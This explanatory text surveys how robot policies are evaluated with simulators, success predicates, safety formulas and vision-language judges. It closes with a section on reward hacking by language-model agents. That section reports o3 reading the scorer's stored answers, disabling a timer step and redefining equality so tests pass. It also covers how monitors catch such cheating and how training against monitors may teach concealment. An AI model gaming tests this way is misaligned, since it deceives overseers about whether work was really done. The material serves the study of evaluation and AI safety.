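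A simulator that halved every policy's real success rate would still have a perfect correlation with the real results and no rank violation. These measures can therefore support using a simulator to choose among policies, but not to decide whether a policy is good enough.

A single very bad policy can also produce a high correlation. A simulator that gave RoboArena's six best policies identical scores and the seventh a much lower one would have a correlation of 0.97 with the average progress reported above, even though it detected only the one difference that was already obvious.

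Earlier results were mixed. Atreya and colleagues note that even simulators built for realism cover a limited range of tasks and sometimes fail to reflect real performance. SIMPLER, a 2024 simulator, supplied the standard code for calculating rank violation. In the AnyRank study, a video model's scores correlated at only 0.05 with real results for the six best RoboArena policies. Another video model, fine-tuned on recordings of a robot playing, reached 0.89 on one towel-folding task.

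### A video model that can show failure

Most recordings of robots show successful attempts, so a video model trained on them tends to generate successes even when the robot's actions should lead to failure. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a generated video in which the robot opens its gripper and the cup stays in the air.

Tu and colleagues tried to correct this without collecting videos of failures. They altered the actions from successful attempts, for instance by making the gripper reopen after closing. Their model generated several videos for each altered sequence, and a reinforcement-learning procedure rewarded those that followed the actions and looked physically plausible. After this training, the model's videos of dropped objects became more realistic.

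They then used the model to assess six policies from RoboArena in 90 matched sessions each. The model received the starting image and the policy's actions and generated the rest of the attempt. GPT-5, a language model that can also interpret images, judged from the generated videos whether each attempt had succeeded. The resulting success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983 and differed from them by 2.4 percentage points on average. The rank violation was 0.002, which came from two policies that the model rated equal although one had really succeeded once more than the other in 90 sessions.

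This is a much better result than the 0.05 in the AnyRank study, and the small average error means that the model's predictions were close to the real results as well as in the right order. But the test covered only six policies, and by the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.983 over six points has a 95 percent interval from about 0.84 to 0.998. The model had also trained on recordings from the type of robot used in RoboArena, so the test does not show how well it would do with a different type.

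The actions appear to come from the real sessions. If so, the model reconstructed the outcomes of trials that had already taken place, which is easier than replacing those trials. To replace them, the policy would have to choose each action based on the generated images. A mistake in one image could then lead to an action the robot would never have taken in reality, and later images would depend on that action.

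The language model adds another possible source of error. People judged the real attempts, while GPT-5 judged the generated ones. If the video model generated too many failures and GPT-5 counted too many attempts as successes, the two errors could partly cancel. Having GPT-5 judge the real recordings too would help separate these errors. Neither the video model nor its judge can measure how hard a robot squeezed an object.

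The agreement might also break down if developers trained policies inside the same model. An agent that practised in a world where cups stay up after it releases them could learn to let go too early, and a test in that world would count the attempt as a success. Developers would need to test the newly trained policies on real robots to find out whether the agreement still held.

For now, the safest use of a simulator is to help allocate real trials. Badithela and colleagues use simulated results to help decide how AnyRank first divides its error risk among the pairs, but the final ranking depends only on real attempts. A bad simulator can therefore waste trials, but the chance of a wrong ranking stays within the stated limit. On the towel-folding task, where the correlation was 0.89, AnyRank needed 195 real attempts with simulation and 204 without it.

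## Automatic judges of success

Researchers often need an automatic judge of success, because training and testing a policy can produce many thousands of rollouts, far more than people can watch. Some judges are success predicates, which test the state of a simulator. Others are temporal-logic formulas, which score a whole rollout, or vision-language models, which evaluate images of it. Tu and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 to judge whether the robots in their generated videos had succeeded. All of these judges make mistakes, which researchers can measure by comparing the judges' verdicts with people's.

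### What a success predicate leaves out

A success predicate is a short program that reads positions, angles and contacts from the simulator and returns true or false. It runs almost instantly and always returns the same result for the same state, but someone has to decide in advance which facts count as success. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes predicates that passed failed attempts in RoboCasa365, a simulator of household kitchens. A robot told to place a mug under a coffee dispenser left the mug lying on its side, and passed because the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper had moved away. Another robot, told to lower the heat under a kettle, turned the knob up but passed because the knob was still within the low range. Each predicate tested only part of the task, much as the Lego reward tested only the height of the brick's bottom face.

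Predicates also mark some good work as failure. In one task from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, a robot has to put two mugs on two plates. The predicate requires the centre of each mug to be less than 30 mm horizontally from the centre of its plate. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, examined 50 rollouts of π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The predicate marked five as failures, although in all five both mugs were resting on their plates and the robot had missed the limit by less than 4 mm. Counting these rollouts as successes raises the policy's success rate from 90 to 100 percent, the same as that of a rival policy that had looked better.

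### Scoring a whole rollout with a formula

A formula in signal temporal logic can measure by how much an agent passed or failed, and it can cover what happens on the way to the goal. To use one in a simulator, a tester has to connect each term in the formula to a number the simulator computes. SPECOLA is a tool for doing this. It has an adapter for each simulator, which lists the objects, regions, robots and contacts in a scene, along with properties such as position, torque and force. The tester picks the relevant properties and writes conditions on them. For a task in which a robot puts a bowl in the bottom drawer and closes it, the conditions might require that the drawer ends up closed, that every contact force on the robot stays below 140 newtons, and that the wrist motors never receive a command above 12 newton-metres. SPECOLA checks that each name in the conditions exists in the scene,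 then reads the properties after every action and updates the scores.

The score for "force below 140 newtons" at one moment is 140 minus the force. If a condition must hold throughout a period, the tool takes the lowest score in that period. If it must hold at least once, the tool takes the highest. For two conditions joined by "and", it takes the lower of the two scores. Suppose the force is 90, 120 and 155 newtons at three successive steps. The scores are 50, 20 and −15, so the rollout breaks the rule "always below 140" by 15 newtons.

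These margins can show which verdicts should be rechecked. In a task where the robot had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket, one rollout passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although in both cases the pudding lay just inside the basket. A third failed by 448.5 mm because the robot had put a carton of juice in the basket instead. A success rate does not distinguish between the second and third rollouts.

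Formulas can also test whether a success lasts. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let a policy called OpenVLA-OFT continue for one more second in 47 rollouts where it had passed the two-mug test. The goal held for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one rollout, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again. LIBERO's predicate counted all 47 as successes because LIBERO ends a rollout at the first moment of success. With more time, the robot might have put the mug back down in some of the other 31 rollouts, so they may not all be failures.

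A formula still depends on the person who writes it. The tool can confirm that a drawer with a certain name exists, but not that it is the drawer in the instruction. The choice of limits can also greatly change the result. In a task that involved pressing a stove button, 42 of OpenVLA-OFT's 49 successful rollouts broke the 140-newton rule. When the researchers changed the rule to allow brief contact of up to 280 newtons, only 15 of the same rollouts broke it.

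### Finishing a task and finishing it safely

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies formulas of this kind to 24 vision-language-action policies in LIBERO and RoboCasa365. These policies turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The formulas cover eight kinds of harm, including hard contact with furniture, moving an object unrelated to the task, tilting a held object, letting it slip, and overloading a joint. Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so the limit on tilting does not apply when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

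Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded in more than 90 percent of their rollouts, yet each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of its rollouts. In RoboCasa365, between 38 and 56 percent of each policy's successful rollouts broke a rule. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, at 81.9 percent, but ranked sixth of nine for safety. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), which tests policies in new scenes designed around hazards, also reports a clear gap between completing tasks and meeting strict safety requirements.

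To compare violations measured in newtons, millimetres and degrees, Fan and colleagues put each on a scale from 0 to 1:

severity = min(1, amount over the limit / (severe value − limit))

The limit for contact force is 200 newtons and the severe value is 400. A contact of 201 newtons therefore scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and one of 500 scores 1. A rollout's severity is that of its worst violation. π0, the kitchen policy with the fewest unsafe successes, had the most severe violations on average. This is partly because it seldom succeeded at all, and an unsafe failure raises the severity without adding to the unsafe successes.

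The percentages depend heavily on the force limits. Mensah and Kress-Gazit set theirs at 140 newtons and Fan and colleagues at 200, although both cite the same technical standard. That standard concerns contact between robots and people, and these simulated scenes contain no people. The simulator also calculates contact only once per time step, so it can misjudge the peak force of a brief impact. Rankings vary less than percentages, but halving the force limits still changed the safety ranking considerably.

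The task itself may cause some violations. In one kitchen task, where the robot moves an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout by every policy broke a rule. Either the task can hardly be done without the contact the rule forbids, or the rule is too strict for the task. Fan and colleagues leave that decision to whoever writes the specification.

### Fixing the conditions before seeing the outcome

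A vision-language model doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, so in principle it could also judge a physical robot. If it receives only the instruction and pictures of the result, it has to infer what counts as success, and its criteria are often too strict. For example, if the instruction is to put something in a cabinet, the model may judge the attempt a failure because the cabinet door is open, even though the door was open at the start and nobody asked the robot to close it.

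Lyu and colleagues designed PROVE to settle the requirements first. It works in four steps:

1. From the instruction alone, a vision-language model lists up to four physical conditions for success.
2. It revises the list after seeing the starting scene and close-up pictures of the target object.
3. An image generator edits the starting scene to show what success might look like. The model uses this goal image to make the conditions more exact, for instance about where an object should rest.
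4. With the conditions fixed, the model sees 18 images from the last second of the rollout, taken by three cameras, and has to confirm every condition. It no longer sees the goal image.

Suppose the instruction is to turn on a toaster oven by setting its timer. The first list has four conditions: the timer is above zero, the indicator is lit, a control is in the "on" position and the door is closed. The model removes the door condition after it is given the starting scene, and the indicator condition after it is given the goal image. The timer and control conditions remain.

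To test the method, one annotator labelled 6,500 rollouts of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 65 kitchen actions, without seeing any automatic verdict. The annotator marked 3,762 as successes and 2,738 as failures, so a judge that always answered "success" would have agreed with 58 percent of the labels.

| Judge | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success predicates | 22.32% | 37.16% | 69.09% |
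| GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly | 14.50% | 13.42% | 86.12% |
| Conditions from the instruction only | 17.02% | 17.81% | 82.52% |
| Conditions from the instruction and scene | 18.01% | 7.81% | 87.89% |
| PROVE | 5.84% | 1.22% | 96.83% |
| PROVE, with the goal image also shown at verification | 13.26% | 6.91% | 90.42% |

All the versions that write conditions use a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The starting scene mainly reduced wrong rejections, because the model's conditions no longer required unnecessary changes. The goal image cut wrong acceptances by two-thirds. PROVE reached 96.88 percent with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in place of the small model, so the method mattered more than the choice of model.

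However, the direct judge had less information, because it wasn't shown the starting scene or the target object. No version used those pictures without written conditions, and none wrote its conditions after seeing the outcome. The results show that the whole procedure works much better than direct judging, but not how much of the gain comes from fixing the conditions in advance.

A second annotator relabelled 1,000 of the rollouts and agreed with the first on 95.4 percent. PROVE's higher figure does not show that it is more accurate than a person, because both figures measure agreement with the first annotator. If the two people made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 2.4 percent of the time, and a perfect judge would have agreed with the first annotator on only about 97.6 percent. It is therefore hard to tell PROVE from a perfect judge using these labels. The team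 also wrote both the annotator's rubric and the rules in PROVE's prompts, so some of the agreement may come from shared conventions about borderline cases.

Of PROVE's 206 errors, 160 were failures accepted as successes. Most errors involved switching on appliances or closing things completely, where the evidence may be a brief light or a one-millimetre gap. PROVE also checks only the final second, so a robot that hit a cupboard halfway through would pass if everything looked right at the end. A formula on contact force could detect the collision.

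All these tests took place in one simulator. PROVE judges from ordinary images, but it used the simulator's records to find the target object for the close-up pictures. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an object detector or a photograph could do this for a physical robot, but they have not tried it.

### Why the goal image made verification worse

When Lyu and colleagues showed the judge a picture of success for comparison, PROVE's agreement fell from 96.83 to 90.42 percent.

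The generated image shows only one way to succeed. Suppose a robot has to put a bowl on the counter, and the image shows the bowl to the left of the sink. The model can learn from the image that the bowl should rest on the counter with the gripper open. But if it still has the image when it judges, it may wrongly reject a bowl to the right of the sink. This would explain why wrong rejections rose from 1.22 to 6.91 percent.

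Wrong acceptances also rose, from 5.84 to 13.26 percent. The generated goal image shows everything the judge checks for, so a model that confuses it with the real frames could credit the robot with something that appears only in the generated image. Lyu and colleagues say only that the image probably distracts the judge from the real frames. Generated images also contain errors. One showed a refrigerator door with a second handle, and another replaced an item of food with a copy of the one above it.

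Adding the image at verification had a different effect when the conditions came only from the instruction and starting scene. It lowered wrong acceptances from 18.01 to 13.95 percent, perhaps because the image supplied details missing from the conditions. But wrong rejections more than doubled, from 7.81 to 18.77 percent, and overall agreement fell.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

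A tester who knows how often a judge errs can try to correct the success rate it reports. Let p be the true success rate, a the rate of wrong acceptance and r the rate of wrong rejection. The judge reports success for the true successes it doesn't reject and the true failures it accepts, so the reported rate q is

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

For the predicates, this gives 0.579 × 0.628 + 0.421 × 0.223, or about 0.458. They reported 46 percent success where the annotator saw 58 percent. In counts, they accepted 611 failures and rejected 1,398 successes, which left 787 too few. Solving for p gives the correction:

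p = (q − a) / (1 − a − r)

Here the corrected rate is (0.458 − 0.223) / (1 − 0.223 − 0.372), which recovers the 58 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator is about 0.41, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in q by about 2.5.

With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake would cancel for a policy that truly succeeded 37.5 percent of the time. The predicates would overstate the success rate of a worse policy and understate that of a better one. Cancellation can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. GPT-6.1 Sol, judging directly, reported 56.2 percent success and PROVE reported 59.6 percent, both within two points of the annotator's 57.9 percent. Yet the direct judge misjudged 902 rollouts and PROVE misjudged 206. Either judge might be acceptable to someone who needs only an average,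 but studying the failures or training on the verdicts requires the individual verdicts to be right.

### Why the correction does not carry over

The formula works only if a and r are the same for the policy being tested as for the policy on which they were measured. This can be checked because Lyu and colleagues ran four other policies from the same 6,500 starting points. In the table, the error rates for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 are based on the annotator's labels, and the other error rates are calculated by assuming that PROVE's verdicts are correct. The last column shows the formula's results using the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 error rates.

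| Policy | Success by predicates | Success by PROVE | Predicates' wrong acceptance | Predicates' wrong rejection | "Corrected" success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 45.8% | 59.6% | 22.3% | 37.2% | 58% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.1% | 41.1% | 21.1% | 1.2% | 76% |
| PRTS | 66.1% | 43.9% | 55.9% | 21.0% | 108% |
| RLDX-1 | 70.0% | 40.1% | 53.7% | 5.8% | 118% |
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.8% | 46.3% | 80.0% | 5.4% | 159% |

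Three of the corrected rates are impossible, and the fourth is far above PROVE's figure. For these four policies, the predicates gave success rates 12 to 40 points higher than PROVE's, although they had understated the success of Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks last of the five policies by the predicates but first by PROVE. Among the other four, switching from the predicates to PROVE moves RLDX-1 from second place to last and cuts Awomo-0.5I's lead from 16.8 points to 2.4.

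The error rates change because policies fail in different ways. Suppose a predicate accepts 5 percent of rollouts in which the robot drops a mug on the floor and 90 percent of those in which it leaves the mug on its side. It wrongly accepts 22 percent of a policy's failures if four-fifths of them are drops and the rest are tipped mugs, but 73 percent if those proportions are reversed. It is less clear why the predicates rejected so many of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's successes.

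To check PROVE's verdicts, annotators reviewed all 8,677 rollouts on which it disagreed with the predicates, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. They agreed with PROVE in 95.42 percent of cases, which is strong evidence that the predicates overestimated these policies' success. But nobody reviewed the other 17,323 rollouts, on which both judges might have made the same mistake. PROVE's error rates were also measured on a single policy and may not hold for others. PROVE ranks GR00T N1.5 above RLDX-1 by one percentage point, which is too small a difference to trust.

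A safer correction starts with human labels for the policy under test. The tester takes random samples of the rollouts the judge accepted and of those it rejected, has people label both, and computes

p = q × (share of accepted rollouts that truly succeeded) + (1 − q) × (share of rejected rollouts that truly succeeded)

For Awomo-0.5I, PROVE accepted 50.5 percent of the rollouts that the predicates accepted and 18.9 percent of those they rejected. If people gave the same verdicts, the estimate would be 0.868 × 0.505 + 0.132 × 0.189, or about 46 percent. With 100 labels in each sample, it would be accurate to within about 9 points. People would have to label new rollouts for every policy, which an automatic judge was supposed to make unnecessary, but 200 labels are far fewer than 6,500.

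### When the judge becomes the reward

An automatic judge can also supply the reward for training. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) asked whether more accurate judges train better robots. They gave 22 vision-language models 2,831 videos of real robots, each with an instruction. The models rated the robot's progress from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and their ratings were compared with ones that people had verified. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was off by an average of 0.69 points. RoboReward 8B, a smaller model trained for this task, was off by an average of 0.67.

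Recordings of failures are scarce, so the researchers made their own by pairing successful videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Without these examples, the average error of a smaller version of their model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

In simulation, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The team then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using rewards from a person or from one of two models, and tested each policy in 20 trials.

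| Source of the reward | Toy monkey placed on a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the monkey task, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the two models (p = 0.014 by Fisher's exact test), but it could more easily explain the gap between RoboReward and the person (p = 0.19). The Gemini model's average error on the benchmark was only a quarter of a level larger than RoboReward's, yet the policies trained with Gemini were much worse. Average error can hide a serious flaw, as it would for Gleave and colleagues' Mirage reward, and it counts overrating and underrating equally. It also varied between sets of recordings. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 0.40 of a level on one set and 1.49 on another, so a tester can't assume that a judge's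 average error will be the same for a new robot or kitchen.

Failed recordings are hard to use for training a reward model because nobody has marked how much progress the robot made at each moment. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of label, progress values and comparisons between videos. The method assumes that progress in a successful demonstration rises steadily from 0 to 1. For a failure, the model only has to learn that a successful video of the same task is better. It also learns from videos played partly in reverse, where the robot appears to undo its work, and from videos paired with the wrong instruction. The two videos in each comparison always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

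Liang and colleagues trained the model on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. In several uses, including reinforcement learning on real robots, they report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times as high as with the best alternative. The labels are still approximations. If a robot spends half its time reaching for a cup and half carrying it, it has not necessarily done half the job when it touches the cup. A video marked as a failure may also contain better work than some successes.

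PROVE takes about ten seconds to judge a rollout and needs a generated image, which makes it slow for training. Lyu and colleagues therefore used its verdicts on 32,500 other rollouts to train a smaller model, PROVE-Lite, which takes 0.27 seconds. PROVE-Lite's verdicts matched the annotator's on 91.20 percent of the benchmark. Its wrong-acceptance rate was 6.21 percent and its wrong-rejection rate was 10.69 percent. It isn't given the starting scene, so it can't determine whether a robot turned a knob up or down.

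PROVE-Lite gives both a verdict S, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a completion score C between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = 0.8S + 0.2C

If an object rests stably but straddles the edge of a cabinet shelf, C is 0.58. The attempt still counts as a failure, so its reward is 0.2 × 0.58, or 0.116. An attempt that achieves nothing earns 0. The researchers trained copies of one policy with different rewards on 15 tasks, then tested each version in 1,200 new attempts.

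| Reward used in training | Success by PROVE | Success by predicates |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Predicates | 52.0% | 52.7% |
| PROVE-Lite's verdict only | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| PROVE-Lite's verdict and completion score | 56.6% | 56.8% |

PROVE-Lite was trained on PROVE's labels, so a policy that learned to exploit a mistake they share would look successful in the PROVE column. The predicates offer a partial check because they did not supply those labels. Their scores put the four versions in the same order as PROVE's, and are even higher for the policies trained on PROVE-Lite than for the one trained on the predicates. However, people did not judge the trained policies, and the predicates' errors are large.

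The training was also too short to test how well the reward resists exploitation. Each policy made only 40 training attempts per task in each run. Suppose a robot closes a refrigerator properly in 60 percent of attempts and leaves it wide open in the rest, for an average reward of 0.6. If it learns to leave a tiny gap that PROVE-Lite always mistakes for a closed door, it can earn 1 every time. Longer training would push the robot towards leaving the gap, and the wrong-acceptance rate for that policy would rise from about 6 percent to 100 percent. PROVE might not reveal the problem, because it can misjudge small gaps too.

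The same difficulty arises when formulas supply the training signal. Fan and colleagues used their safety rules to pick the better of two successful rollouts, and trained π0.5 on 607 such pairs. The share of rollouts that broke no rule rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 percent. The test used new starting positions but the same rules, so it shows that the policy learned to satisfy those rules more often, but not whether the robot became safer in ways they don't cover.

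### One model designs the reward and another scores the result

A language model can also write the reward function, as one did for Li and colleagues' simulated robots. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 divides an instruction into steps and writes several reward functions. After a policy has trained on each, GPT-5 scores every step from videos of the results, keeps the best reward function and revises it. The cycle runs five times. The paper mainly compares this method with Eureka, an earlier one that revises rewards using numerical results but no video.

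In one task, a simulated humanoid was instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The humanoid trained with Eureka's reward threw the package. The one trained with an early reward from the new method leaned on the package with its body, which passed the simulator's test of success but didn't follow the instruction. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and rewrote the reward so that the humanoid earned nothing for moving the package unless both hands were touching it.

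The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, watch videos of the finished policies and rate how well they followed their instructions. They converted its five-point ratings to scores from 0 to 1. Across four humanoid tasks, the new method averaged 0.70, Eureka 0.47 and rewards written by people 0.25. By the simulator's predicates, the new method succeeded in 42 percent of attempts, slightly less often than Eureka. The new method's advantage on these tasks therefore depends entirely on GPT-4.1's ratings.

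That comparison may favour the new method, because GPT-5 had already selected the reward functions whose results it judged best on video, while Eureka never used video. If both OpenAI models tend to overrate a robot whose hands are hidden behind a box, GPT-5 would select reward functions that produce more such robots, and GPT-4.1 would give those robots high scores. Neither of the comparison's two measures involves a human judge.

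The difference between pushing a package and throwing it is easy to see, so GPT-4.1 is probably right about the most obvious cases. This task can also be checked without a language model. The simulator records when each hand touches the package, and a formula could require both hands to stay in contact while the package moves.

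## Observations of language-model agents trained at scale

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it run commands, edit files and read the results. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For programming tasks, the scorer is usually a set of tests, which run the agent's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Tests cover only what their writer thought to check, as do the success predicates in a robot simulator.

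Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug in a calendar program. Six fail the tests and earn 0. One repairs the program, and another adds a line that returns the expected answer for each date in the tests. Both earn 1. A common training rule compares each attempt with the average, here 0.25, and makes the steps of an above-average attempt more likely in proportion to the difference, so it strengthens the repair and the trick equally. If the trick is easier to find by chance, later batches contain more of it and training strengthens it more often.

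Outside researchers usually test an agent only after training, using their own tasks. The agent earns no reward in these tests, so cheating in them is evidence of a habit it acquired in training, on tasks the researchers never saw.

### Scores without solutions

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected examples of models exploiting the way their work was scored. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait for the processor, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined equality so that comparing its output with the correct answer always gave "true".

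How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the tasks. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of around 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the agent could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led the agent to consider bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software connecting the model to its tools was different.

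o3 could state what the user wanted, unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no information about what a race is for. METR showed o3 the plan for the graphics task and asked ten times whether it followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR then tried different instructions on one RE-Bench task, with 20 runs for each wording. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints some of the results. o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs (80 percent) with the original wording and in 19 (95 percent) when told to use only methods the designer likely intended. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the instruction probably did not make matters worse, but it plainly did not solve the problem. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists, with real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

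Human testers had a cash incentive to score well on METR's tasks, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the same way. But the testers also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

METR's explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and that METR's tests resemble the tasks developers train models on. This is plausible, but METR could not check it by retraining the same agent with a different reward, as Leike and colleagues could have done in their gridworlds. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which training tasks, if any, had rewarded the trick with the equality sign.

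### Finding the cheats

METR found these cases by two methods. On RE-Bench, where scores have no upper limit, researchers inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every run on the same kind of task and found far more of it, because many attempts to cheat had failed and earned nothing. HCAST scores stop at 1, so a run that cheats successfully can get the same score as an honest one. For those tasks, another language model read the records and flagged suspicious ones for people to check.

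METR compared the two methods, a language model and a search for high scores, on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The language model found four cheats and the search found three, including two that both found, for a total of five. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have not caught. Here, the same calculation gives an estimated total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cheats, one more than METR knew about. The counts are very small, and the estimate assumes that one method is no more likely to miss a cheat that the other missed. That assumption may not hold, because both methods would probably miss a subtle cheat with an ordinary score.

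People also disagree about what counts as cheating. In one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers to some contest problems were stored nearby, and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating but acknowledged that it is unclear whether trying to use answers that don't exist qualifies.

METR warns that penalising an agent in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating would also reward cheating that the monitor misses. It recommends using the monitor to find loopholes in the scorer and then closing them. After training against a monitor, detected cheating could fall because the agent cheats less or because it hides its cheating better, and the count of detected cases would be the same either way.

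Later agents still cheat, at very different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest probability of cheating, at 11 percent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent, Gemini and DeepSeek models at 75 percent, and Grok at 78 percent. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, said that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating, but METR did not find this with o3. The figures are useful for comparing models because they all come from one benchmark. They do not show how often the models cheat in ordinary use, just as o3's 30 percent rate on RE-Bench did not show its rate on HCAST.

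### Passing the tests and still unfit to use

An agent can pass its tests without cheating and still not have done what the user needed. To measure this, METR took 18 past requests for changes from two open-source projects, 15 from one and three from the other. It chose requests for which the original programmer had written tests, starting with those that had taken people the least time. The 18 requests had taken between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one without seeing the tests.

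The agent passed the tests in 38 percent of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions, one per task, and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes. Eleven had failed the tests. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and one did not do the main thing requested. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original programmer took to do the whole job.

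Four submissions is a very small sample. If half of all passing submissions were fit to merge, all four would still be unfit one time in sixteen. The reviewers did not work on the projects, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. METR had also excluded runs in which the agent found the original programmer's solution online.

A larger study followed in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem gives the agent a description of a fault and the code from before the fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing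 whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would be reported as 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

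The maintainers rejected some changes for style, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the fault. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had only one try, whereas a human programmer can revise a change after a review, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

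If training on tests improved test scores more than it improved the work, the gap between them should grow with each generation of models. METR found some evidence of this. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' approval, with a standard error of 5.5. But among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the study doesn't settle whether the gap is growing.

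### Correct work that fails the tests

Tests also reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. Three experts had already screened each problem in 2024 to remove unfair tests. The audit covered the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4 percent).

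| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests check for things nobody asked for | 18.8% | The original change fixed three faults, the description covers one, and the tests cover all three |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI chose. It chose ones that agents kept failing, which made problems with unfair tests more common in the sample than in the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems would be flawed, or 16 percent.

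METR's maintainers found far fewer wrong rejections. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed change for only one problem. The two results are compatible. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, whether or not a given agent had written one. METR counted failed changes that its maintainers would have accepted, and they could turn down working code for poor style. METR's figure of one in 27 is also imprecise, with a Wilson interval of about 1 to 18 percent.

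An unfair test can also reward an agent for having seen the solution, since an agent working only from the problem description would fail. Because the projects are public, their original solutions may be in models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems the auditors considered almost impossible. One of these problems required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce original fixes or problem descriptions.

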